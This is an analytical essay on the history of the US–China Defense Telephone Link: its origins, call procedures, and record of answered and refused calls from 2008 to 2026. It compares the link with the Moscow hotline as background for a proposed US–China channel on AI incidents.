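# The 2008 US–China Defense Telephone Link as a warning for an AI hotline

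## How the US–China defense hotline came about and how it works

The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) is a secure line between the US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense. The two governments agreed in February 2008 to set it up. People who write about artificial intelligence cite it because China has declined or ignored several American calls in crises, most famously after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. They also cite it because the two countries agreed in September 2026 to create a separate channel for AI incidents. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, for example, Karson and Koh give the line's record as one of their reasons for wanting something new.

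A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or militaries, set up in advance for use in a crisis. When one side does something alarming, the other has to guess what it means, and a call lets the first side correct a wrong guess before anyone acts on it. The call need not settle the underlying dispute. Washington and Moscow had such a link from 1963. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) suggest that this experience may have led American officials to expect quick replies from China too.

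### The presidential line and the calls of 1999 and 2001

The first US–China link grew out of a crisis during which the two countries had no such link. In 1995 and 1996 China held missile exercises directed at Taiwan, and the US sent aircraft carriers to the area. A former US defense official later told the trade paper Defense News (*China, U.S. To Create Hot Line*) that both Taiwan and China were surprised that nobody in Washington had told them the carriers were coming. When Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, visited China in December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked him what he had been thinking during the crisis. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," he replied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

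By then, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin had already spoken publicly about a direct line between them. The *Executive Agreements Database* of Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith dates the agreement on it to 29 April 1998. The line connected only the presidents, so the two militaries still had no telephone link. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed in January 1998, provided only for meetings about safety at sea and in the air, not for communication during a crisis.

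The presidential line had its first serious test within about a year. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days, Freeman and McFarland write, and China suspended contacts between the two militaries. Karson and Koh say the unanswered calls were made on the presidential line.

Accounts of the 2001 crisis disagree about the route of the calls as well as the wait. On Sunday 1 April, a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea with a fighter from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The fighter crashed, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard (Best, Chapman and colleagues, *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, 2001). Prueher was by then the US ambassador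 in Beijing. According to an embassy oral history in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), he sought a meeting at the Foreign Ministry as soon as he heard about the collision, but found "no one home". Prueher himself recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that the ministry was not accepting calls from the embassy.

Accounts differ on how long Prueher's calls went unanswered. The Los Angeles Times (2001), citing American officials less than two weeks after the collision, reported that he needed almost half a day to find someone at the Foreign Ministry to talk to, partly because Chinese government offices more or less shut on Sundays. Freeman and McFarland also give 12 hours. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, say instead that China answered no calls for 24 hours, and they quote John Keefe, who then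 worked at the embassy, on "the day of phone calls not returned". The shorter figure is better supported for the Foreign Ministry because it comes from officials speaking soon after the collision. The longer one may include other offices, since the Congressional Research Service reports that the PLA also failed to answer or return Prueher's calls.

It is less clear whether anyone tried the presidential line in 2001. Morris and Marcrum say that it was not used. The former official cited by Defense News said that Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, refused to answer the phone, and Karson and Koh also list 2001 among the unanswered calls on that line. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in George W. Bush's White House, told The Christian Science Monitor for *US-China conundrum* that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. These accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a line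 on which no one answers has in one sense not been used. But the claims about calls to the leadership rest on recollections from seven or more years later, while the ambassador's calls to the Foreign Ministry are well attested. The DTL did not yet exist in 1999 or 2001, so neither episode can count as a failure of it.

### From an American proposal to the agreement of 2008

A former official cited by Defense News traced the idea of a military line to the 2001 collision. The Washington Times (2007) noted that American officers could not reach any Chinese officers at the time, despite years of exchanges meant to improve relations. Staff from both sides held preliminary talks in 2003. In February 2004, Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, formally proposed a hotline at the Defense Consultative Talks, a regular meeting of senior defense officials.

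The PLA resisted the new line for more than three years. The former official said it objected because a hotline already existed. The objection had some merit, since a second telephone would not obviously help if Chinese leaders had chosen not to answer the first. The same official thought the new line was largely symbolic. The Americans argued that it would reach different people, those who command or speak for the forces involved.

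The Chinese position changed at a defense conference in Singapore in June 2007, when Lieutenant General Zhang Qinsheng, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, said that the PLA would discuss a hotline. President Hu Jintao told Bush in September that he was willing to establish one, and the PLA agreed in principle during a visit by Defense Secretary Robert Gates in November. The Congressional Research Service gives these dates but no reason for the change. Relations were bad that year. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in January, and in November it refused American warships entry to Hong Kong. Freeman and McFarland argue that China often negotiates about crisis communication after a period of tension, as a way of repairing relations. If they are right, China's agreement to set up the hotline was weak evidence that it would answer calls.

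David Sedney, a US deputy assistant secretary of defense, and Major General Qian Lihua, head of the Chinese defense ministry's Foreign Affairs Office, signed the hotline agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008. It took effect the same day, according to a U.S. Department of State list of international agreements. The two sides also signed an arrangement under which Chinese military archives would help Americans search for personnel missing since the Korean War. The Chinese ministry published no details of either document at the time, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008), but Chinese officials said the line was meant to give defense and military leaders instant contact, especially in emergencies.

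Sedney similarly told reporters that the line was for "emergency, crisis or important issues that need immediate communication", according to AFP's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline* (2008). He added that the two sides still had to work out how they would use it, for which issues and when. They had therefore agreed on the line's purpose and equipment before deciding how to use it in practice. The former official in Defense News warned at the time that nothing guaranteed the Chinese military would use the line in a crisis.

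*Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) reported that the US had more than 40 such links with other countries, so the arrangement was familiar to the Pentagon. The PLA had almost no experience with them. AFP expected the American link to be its first with any foreign military, but Chinascope's *Sino-Russia Military Hotline* records that the PLA made its first such call to Russia.

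Gates made the first call on the DTL on 9 April 2008, to General Liang Guanglie, the new Chinese defense minister. In a brief conversation, Gates congratulated Liang on his appointment, Liang thanked the US for aid after a severe winter storm, and they discussed how substantive dialogue could prevent miscalculation. The call was a courtesy and a test of the equipment, and neither man needed an urgent answer.

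### How officials arrange a call

Two offices arrange each call on the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) in writing before the principals speak, so a minister cannot just pick up the phone and reach a counterpart.

The fullest public account of the procedure dates from 2015 and belongs to a second set of agreements. In November 2014 the two defense establishments signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. A notification here is a message telling the other side the facts of an event. The memorandum began with two annexes, on exchanging information about defense policy and on observing exercises, and left room for more. The two sides signed an annex on "notification of military crisis" on 18 September 2015, according to Defense Mirror's *China, US Sign Annexes On Military Crisis Reporting, Encounters In Air* (2015). In China Daily's *China, US seal deals on defense*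 (2015), a Chinese defense ministry spokesman explained that the annex was to regulate how the two ministries used their telephone hotline to notify each other of a military crisis.

The annex, whose text the USC US-China Institute reproduces, sets out these steps:

1. One side's designated office sends a written proposal. The offices are the US Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Chinese ministry's Foreign Affairs Office. The proposal gives the names and titles of the caller and the person the caller wants to reach, the reason for the call, a preferred time and an alternative, and the type of connection: voice, video or a non-secure telephone line.
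2. For an ordinary call, the proposing side should give 48 hours' notice. During a crisis it may request a call without advance notice.
3. The receiving side should reply in writing, yes or no, within 24 hours.
4. If the person requested is unavailable during a crisis, either side may propose someone else. If the two offices cannot agree on a time, either may delegate the call to a lower-ranking official or officer.
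5. The call should take place at a time that suits both sides, preferably within 48 hours of the first proposal. If the DTL is out of order, or circumstances call for it, the two sides should consider non-secure means.

The US defense secretary and the Chinese defense minister are the most prominent users of the line, but other officials have used it too. In May 2008, the head of US Pacific Command used it to speak to a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff. The secretary's and minister's matching titles can mislead, because China's defense minister has no operational command of forces and deals mainly with foreign contacts, according to the Congressional Research Service. A secretary who calls the minister is therefore not speaking to someone who can order a ship or an aircraft to turn around.

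The original link carried secure voice calls. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed an upgrade to video with his Chinese counterpart in May 2014, and the 2015 annex covers both voice and video calls. A video call still requires a written request and a wait for a reply.

The best public source for the 48-hour rule is the 2015 annex, in which the two sides described it as part of the consensus they had reached in 2008. The annex applies the rule to ordinary calls and lifts it for crises in the next sentence. Karson and Koh nevertheless state that the DTL "requires 48 hours' advance notice to set up a call", and give this as a reason it would be too slow for an AI incident.

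The procedure could still be slow in a crisis. The annex sets no shorter deadline for replying in one, so an official could request a call immediately and wait most of a day for a written answer without the other side violating the procedure. The annex also doesn't define a crisis, beyond referring to the scope of the 2008 agreement, so the two governments could disagree about whether they are in one and whether the crisis exception applies.

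### What each side undertook

Under the 2015 annex, both sides agreed to propose calls in writing, reply within a day, offer a substitute when the right person is away, and try to complete the call. The annex words these commitments as things each side "should" do, and the whole mechanism is voluntary. A side that promptly declines a call in writing has still followed the procedure. Failing to reply would breach the procedure, but the annex sets no penalty for it.

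The parent agreement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), is no stricter. It describes the two sides' support as voluntary and allows either to end the arrangement by written notice. The two sides agreed to settle disagreements over its meaning by consultation and not to pass the content of notifications to third parties without written approval. The latter restriction limits what the United States could tell an ally such as Japan about a notification it received.

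The two sides did provide for an annual review. Officers at about the rank of colonel, or civilians of similar standing, are to meet to go over the past year's notifications and discuss the circumstances of every call that either side proposed. If a US defense secretary's request for a call went unanswered, his staff could raise it there, possibly months after the crisis had ended.

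## When the line was answered and when it was not, 2008 to 2026

Less than five weeks after Gates's test call, an American commander had a real reason to use the DTL. Over the following years China answered some American approaches and declined or ignored others. Not all the failures count against the DTL, because in some nobody seems to have tried the line, and in others it is unclear from public accounts which channel was used.

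| Date | Occasion | Who tried to reach whom | DTL? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | Sichuan earthquake | US Pacific commander to PLA general staff | Yes | Answered |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | US military to Chinese military | Probably | No answer at first, talks about 24 hours later |
| December 2016 | China seizes a US underwater drone | US to Chinese ship, by radio | Apparently not | Acknowledged, then ignored |
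| October 2020 | Chinese fear of a US attack | Milley to Li | Yes | Answered |
| January 2021 | Chinese fear of a US attack | Li to Milley | Yes | Answered |
| Early 2021 | No crisis | Austin to Xu | Unclear | Three failed attempts |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Austin and Milley to their counterparts | Unclear | No contact |
| February 2023 | US shoots down a balloon | Austin to Wei | Yes | Declined |
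| September 2024 | No crisis | US Indo-Pacific commander and PLA Southern Theater commander | Yes | Call took place |
| Late 2024 | No crisis | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the PLA | Unclear | Declined or ignored |

### From the Sichuan earthquake to the underwater drone

The earthquake of 12 May 2008 killed more than 68,000 people in Sichuan province. Admiral Timothy Keating, the head of US Pacific Command, used the new line to offer help. *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China* (Garamone, 2008) reports that Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called this the line's first operational use and said that it had "allowed immediate contact in a crisis". Mullen had suggested the hotline himself, so he had reason to praise it. The call was also easy to take, because Keating was offering aid and neither side had to explain a threatening move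 or admit a mistake.

On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, 70 miles south of Hainan. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, told the Associated Press 14 years later what happened when the Americans phoned: "No one answered. It just rang." Her words became the title of *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023), a report on the balloon shootdown. Gunness was talking about 2009, though a reader who sees only the headline will naturally think she meant the balloon. The published quotation does not specify which telephone rang, but the report presents it as an example of trouble with the hotline.

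The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later, and other channels were working within days. *Discussions Aim to Resolve U.S. Ship Incident* (Garamone, 2009) reports that by 11 March the US defense attaché in Beijing was discussing the incident with China's defense ministry, and the Chinese attaché in Washington was speaking to Pentagon officials. Paul Haenle, who worked on China at the White House at the time, recalls in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021) that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve the matter.

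David Sedney, who had signed the hotline agreement for the United States, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff picked up when the Americans tested the line or called with holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready to talk. Then, he said, "Nothing would happen." The Congressional Research Service reports that on a visit to Beijing in July 2011, Mullen still wished he could "pick up the phone" in a crisis.

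In December 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. According to Freeman and McFarland, the Chinese crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone's return and then ignored them. China gave it back within a week. Freeman and McFarland conclude that the DTL was apparently not used, as do Morris and Marcrum, so the case is weak evidence about whether China would have answered. American officials may have thought the line not worth trying, or had a better channel.

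### Milley's calls to Li

The best-documented crisis call took place shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. American intelligence indicated that the Chinese feared an attack. Chinese state media had speculated that President Donald Trump's administration might stage a military crisis, an "October surprise", to improve his chances of re-election. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke to General Li Zuocheng, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, and told him that the United States was not going to attack.

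In spoken testimony to senators in September 2021, transcribed in Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), Milley described the call's purpose and content but did not name the channel. In a memorandum for the same hearing, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, he wrote that all four of his conversations with Li, from December 2019 to January 2021, took place by secure video over the DTL.

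According to Milley, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told him on 22 October to contact Li, his staff took the request to the US attaché's office in Beijing on 26 October, and the generals spoke on 30 October. Milley wrote that such calls took "days if not weeks" to arrange and that he had no other means of communicating with the PLA. Eight days was tolerable for a fear that had been building since the summer, but it would be a long time to wait after a collision at sea.

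It is hard to say how much the call itself achieved, because Li had already heard the message. A Pentagon official responsible for China had spoken by video with his PLA counterpart on 20 October, and the two sides had held a working group on crisis communication on 28 and 29 October. On the 29th, a PLA spokesperson said publicly that Esper had assured China that the United States had no plans to start a crisis. Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track 2 contacts (unofficial talks between experts or retired officials), through which the Pentagon had learned of Chinese worries.

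The reassurance did not last. Milley's staff asked for another conversation on 18 November, but none took place. On 31 December the PLA requested one, offering 8 or 15 January, and on 8 January Milley told Li again that no attack was coming. He noted reports on 30 January that the PLA was lowering its readiness. By then Trump had left office, which might have calmed Chinese leaders without any call. Still, the PLA's request is good evidence that it found the line useful for learning American intentions.

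### The wrong counterpart and the Pelosi visit

Under President Joe Biden, the two sides could not agree on which Chinese official the US defense secretary should talk to. By May 2021 the new secretary, Lloyd Austin, had tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, according to reports cited by Haenle. Xu was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the PLA. Chinese media complained that Austin had broken protocol by not asking for the defense minister, Wei Fenghe.

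Both positions were defensible. Wei had the matching title but commanded no forces, and an earlier secretary, James Mattis, had met Xu three years before. It is unclear whether Austin asked to use the DTL for the calls. The dispute is still relevant to the line because disagreement over whom to name in a request can stop a call before anyone discusses its subject. Austin eventually dealt with Wei, whom he met in Singapore in June 2022.

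Two months later Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Freeman and McFarland write that neither Austin nor Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart. A call probably would not have changed much, because the two governments were in a dispute with little misunderstanding to clear up. American officials said the visit was like "watching two trains on a collision path", with each government convinced that it was within its rights.

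China then suspended most military talks with the United States. Austin and Wei still spoke in November 2022. But Air and Space Forces Magazine reported in January 2023 that Austin failed to get a conversation after a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American RC-135 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. When the balloon appeared a few weeks later, China had already been limiting military contact for about half a year.

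### The balloon

A Chinese balloon crossed the continental United States in the days before an American F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina on Saturday 4 February 2023. American officials said it was spying on military sites. China called it a civilian airship for weather research that had drifted off course.

Immediately after the shootdown, Austin's office asked for a secure call with Wei, who declined. The Pentagon announced this on 7 February, and its spokesman, Brigadier General Patrick Ryder, confirmed the next day that China had "declined to take that call". Late on 9 February, China's defense ministry said it had refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, and that the shootdown had "seriously violated international norms". Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, a later version of the Associated Press report,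 quotes the ministry's statement.

Chinese officials received Austin's request, refused it and later defended the refusal in public. American officials did not always distinguish a refused request from an unanswered phone. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate committee on 9 February that "the PLA is not answering that call". Better equipment or a staffed desk could help when nobody picks up the phone, but neither would have helped Austin.

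Diplomatic channels for discussing the balloon stayed open throughout, although Austin could not talk to the Chinese military. China lodged a formal complaint with the US embassy in Beijing on 6 February, according to NPR's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). On 7 February the diplomat then in charge of the Chinese embassy in Washington protested to officials at the State Department and the National Security Council.

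It is difficult to identify any particular harm from the refusal. The balloon was already down when Austin asked for the call, and no military clash over it followed. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing because of the balloon's flight, not because of Wei's refusal. Air and Space Forces Magazine plausibly judged that the lack of dialogue between senior defense officials had complicated the White House's effort to avoid further escalation. The episode is strong evidence that China will refuse a call in a tense week, but much weaker evidence that the refusal was dangerous, since the United States was mainly trying to explain something it had already done.

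### The return of military talks

Contact between the defense chiefs did not recover that year. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions over his earlier role in buying weapons, and China said he would not speak to Austin while the sanctions remained. American officials rejected this reason. The two men only shook hands at a conference in Singapore in 2023, according to *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024).

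Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. On 21 December General Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor, held a video conference with General Liu Zhenli of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. In January 2024 the two sides held formal talks at the Pentagon, their first in person since January 2020 (Kuramitsu 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). On 16 April Austin spoke by video to China's new defense minister, Admiral Dong Jun, about Ukraine, North Korea, the South China Sea and Taiwan. An American defense official said that China had asked for nothing in return for resuming the talks.

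American officials also said that after the November summit China stopped its unsafe maneuvers around US ships and aircraft, though it continued to harass Philippine vessels. This improvement began before the defense chiefs spoke, so the renewed talks may not have caused it. Both may have come from the same decision by Xi to improve relations.

In September 2024 the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific spoke to the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) identifies this as a DTL video call but lists the Austin–Dong conversation only as a video call. The September call linked two officers who command ships and aircraft, but it was not a response to a crisis.

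The thaw was partial. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Dong declined to meet Austin in November 2024, the first breakdown in the talks in a year. The PLA also did not accept a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon report states in one paragraph that the PLA "denied" this request and in another that it "ignored" it, so even the official account leaves unclear whether the PLA refused or did not reply.

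### New channels in 2025 and 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia in early November 2025 and announced that they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and de-escalate" any problems, but they left the details for later. The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025) reported that direct talks had never restarted after 2022, but the calls of 2023 and 2024 contradict this. It also quotes a narrower, fairer criticism from Politico that the talks had not produced a reliable link for a crisis. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual and expected this one to have little practical effect.

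More contact followed. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026). Around the start of September, the US Indo-Pacific commander and the commander of the PLA's Eastern Theater, which faces Taiwan, held their first bilateral meeting, in Canada. The Chinese commentary *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么 建立机制降低风险* (2026) presents the meeting as a way to lower the risk of misjudgment where friction is most likely. Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus* (2026) describes it as ending a two-year gap in contact between commanders.

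Later in September the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to a Chinese state television report relayed by Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026). Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In a statement carried by Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), American officials said the group discussed "additional channels" and how to communicate quickly. The Chinese summary, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), stressed the consensus between the two presidents and the need to avoid miscalculation. Officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for annual talks on safety at sea and in the air, according to Global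 Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

Neither side reported testing or using the DTL in 2026 in any of these accounts, though they may have done so privately. Meetings held while relations are improving cannot show whether China would take a call during the next crisis.

### Gaps in the public record

Neither government publishes a log of the DTL. The closest substitute is Milley's memorandum, which he released only because members of Congress wanted to know whether he had acted behind Trump's back. It covers about 14 months, in which he and Esper held at least seven conversations with their Chinese counterparts. Morris and Marcrum also wrote in 2022 that the two sides used the line regularly, but for routine business. China does answer calls, contrary to the common belief that it never does, but the more serious criticism is that it often refuses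 to talk about a current dispute.

No one can calculate how often that happens, because much of the relevant information is classified and refusals are more likely than quiet successes to become news. The Pentagon publicized Wei's refusal within three days, while the details of Milley's October call emerged almost a year later. Haenle argues that officials have defused many incidents that never reached the headlines, but he favors military dialogue and gives only the Impeccable as an example, so his claim is not enough to assume many unreported successes. Failures are also undercounted if American officials who expect a refusal don't call at all, since a call that nobody attempts is not recorded as a failure.

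Even with a complete log of calls, the line's effect would be uncertain. Nobody can know what would have happened in October 2020 without Milley's call, or in February 2023 if Wei had taken the call. Chinese records of how leaders interpreted the October call would help, but they are not public. The few known crises also differ in who felt threatened, who had a grievance and what the caller wanted, so comparing the answered calls with the refused ones gives at best a rough idea of what made the difference. The balloon case does show, as China's defense ministry confirmed, that China felt free to refuse a call on a hotline it had agreed to.

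## Why the Moscow hotline was used and the Beijing line often was not

Although both are called hotlines, the Moscow link differed from the DTL in three ways. It carried text, nobody at the other end had to agree to take a message, and both governments feared a nuclear attack when they set it up.

### How the Moscow hotline worked

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1958, according to *Call Me Maybe* (Ruhl, 2023), a study of hotlines for the charity adviser Founders Pledge. By July 1962 both governments had included better communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals (Federation of American Scientists, *Hot Line Agreements*), but they had not acted on the idea when the Cuban missile crisis began that October.

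Messages moved slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans needed more than 12 hours to process a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a second message arrived before they had finished, according to *In Case of Emergency*, a short history of the Moscow hotline. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Khrushchev broadcast one reply on Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route took too long.

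The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. Each side promised to keep its end running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. An American president could therefore get a message to the Soviet leader without first asking whether he was willing to talk. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Because the messages were written, leaders did not risk mishearing a tense voice through an interpreter, and they had time to read carefully before answering.

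Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Washington explained why its Sixth Fleet was moving in the Mediterranean, and Moscow gave assurances that it was seeking a diplomatic end to the fighting, according to The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*. Ruhl categorized all the hotline messages from that war, which are now declassified, and counted 85.7 percent as attempts to manage the crisis, 4.8 percent as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear. Those figures don't measure whether the attempts worked. The two governments used the line again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Freeman and McFarland say it has been used dozens of times in total.

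In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed on events that each side had to report. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires each to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create such a risk. For urgent messages of this kind, the two sides "shall make primary use" of the hotline. The DTL has rules for requesting a call, but no event obliges either side to make one.

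Washington and Moscow later added nuclear risk reduction centers, which exchange routine notifications under arms control treaties. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff at the centers contact each other every two hours to test the line, so somebody is always there.

The Moscow hotline's record is easy to idealize. Neither Washington nor Moscow has ever published a list of its uses. A Finnish farmer cut the cable with his plow in 1965. In 1983, when Soviet officials apparently mistook the NATO exercise Able Archer for preparations to attack, nobody is known to have used the line. Ruhl points out that improving relations could lead two governments both to build a hotline and to settle crises peacefully, without the hotline causing the peace.

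The comparison with Beijing is also somewhat unfair. The two best-documented uses of the Moscow hotline concerned wars between other countries, where neither superpower had just harmed the other. The hardest tests of the Chinese links followed incidents between the US and China themselves, namely an embassy bombing, a midair collision and the balloon shootdown. Kevin Chen notes in *A Crisis in Communication* (2023), a paper from the Singapore research institute RSIS, that Clinton did use the presidential line in 1998 when he wanted Jiang's help to dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

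### Explanations for China's conduct

In 2007, before the DTL existed, Richard Weitz predicted in the Hudson Institute's *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little* that a military hotline "would contribute little" to overcoming differences in how the two defense establishments respond to emergencies. His main evidence was China's anti-satellite test that January. Chinese officials refused to confirm it for two weeks, although foreign governments could reach them through embassies and the United Nations. If officials stay silent when they already have several ways to talk, another telephone will not change much. Weitz thought the Chinese officials feared revealing military weaknesses and had inherited a doctrine that emphasizes deception.

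The most often quoted explanation for Beijing's reluctance is that hotlines make American operations near China safer, and so encourage more of them. Hu Bo, who studies naval strategy at Peking University, wrote in *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023) that Beijing sees a code of conduct for military encounters as "giving seat belts to speeders". Freeman and McFarland apply the image to hotlines too. Hu counts more than ten encounters a day between the two militaries, most of them in waters close to China. Beijing's view, which a commentary in the South China Morning Post sums up as "You are safest when you stay away", is that the Americans could remove the danger by leaving.

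Chinese officials have said much the same in public. Haenle reports that in 2021 the defense ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said Washington should stop claiming to be interested in a hotline as long as it "keeps boosting its military presence" in the region. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. Hu offers no evidence that American patrols increase when communication improves, but China's leaders may act on that belief whether or not it is true.

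Another view is that Chinese strategists find uncertainty useful. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," Michael Green told The Christian Science Monitor. Some Chinese writing supports this. In Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Amanda Hsiao cites a 2018 article in which Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University wrote that escalation "is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict", and a 2011 article in which Zhang Tuosheng, a security scholar in Beijing, described the aim as "fighting without breaking". Both men considered the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996 well managed, because China's show of force showed the Americans how seriously it took the island. An early call to calm the situation would have removed that pressure.

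In the same Christian Science Monitor article, Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington doubted Green's view that the silence was a tactic. He said that Chinese officers want above all to avoid blame, and that nobody is willing to "take bad news up to the top." Freeman and McFarland similarly write that orders flow down the Chinese system more easily than information flows up, and that a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. So nobody speaks until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. This fits Sedney's memory of staff who promised to call back and never did. The difference from Washington is one of degree, since Milley also called Li only after the defense secretary told him to.

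Hu and Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, start from the balance of power. Hu argues in *Systemic obstacles and possible solutions to crisis management* that the US–Soviet and US–China rivalries are not comparable. Wu (2025) sets out the nuclear side of the argument in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* In the Cold War the greatest danger was what Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which either side might strike first because it believed the other was about to. A message that corrected this belief removed the reason to strike, so both sides gained from being able to send one.

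China had far fewer nuclear weapons and worried more about whether they would survive an American first strike, and secrecy helped protect them. Chinese officials had also come to see arms control as a way for stronger powers to hold China back. When China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests, compared with 1,050 by the United States. China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and Wu urges Beijing to drop this attitude and put more weight on reassurance. His argument applies to the DTL only indirectly, since a call about a collision need not reveal anything about missiles.

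Finally, many Chinese writers say that Washington should deal with the political cause of a crisis before asking for help in managing it. Zhang Tuosheng (2025) writes in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* that China will not accept an American habit of "first creating a crisis or risk" and only then asking for help to manage it. His example is Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Asia Times reports that Chinese participants in unofficial talks make the same complaint. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese officials also argue this way about nuclear weapons, saying that the two countries should stabilize their political relationship first. An American would answer that a hotline is for times when the relationship is unstable.

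Several of these scholars nevertheless want hotlines. Zhang Tuosheng concedes that they "have not been an effective tool in crisis management" and asks for more frequent calls at shorter notice. Zhang Gaosheng (2025), in *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management*, wants round-the-clock hotlines at several levels. Hu (2022), in *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, said that the DTL represented "form over substance" but would become "increasingly vital and indispensable". He may have a low opinion of its record partly because he lists Milley's two reassurance calls under a different dialogue, while Milley's own memorandum records them as DTL calls.

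It is hard to know how much such views matter. Joel Wuthnow, writing with Hsiao and colleagues, doubts that senior PLA officers share civilian scholars' outlook. Sungmin Cho, the third contributor, replies in effect that the party at least tolerates these proposals, since they passed the censors.

### October 2020 and February 2023 compared

These explanations are hard to tell apart from refused calls alone, because nearly all of them predict refusal. Comparing a call that China took with one it refused helps. Li spoke to Milley in October 2020, when China feared an American attack. Wei refused to speak to Austin in February 2023, after the balloon shootdown.

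The argument about American patrols explains these two cases poorly. It implies that China would have refused the 2020 call, because China suspected the United States of planning a provocation and the call made it easier for American forces to carry on without causing alarm. It does not fit 2023 very well either, since the balloon was a Chinese craft over America. The related suspicion that Washington uses hotlines to escape blame does fit China's refusal in 2023.

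The demand to settle political causes first also explains only the refusal. The defense ministry's complaint about the "proper atmosphere" fits that demand, but the atmosphere was terrible in 2020, when Li took the call. Washington had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, the two governments were trading insults over COVID-19, and their disputes remained unresolved.

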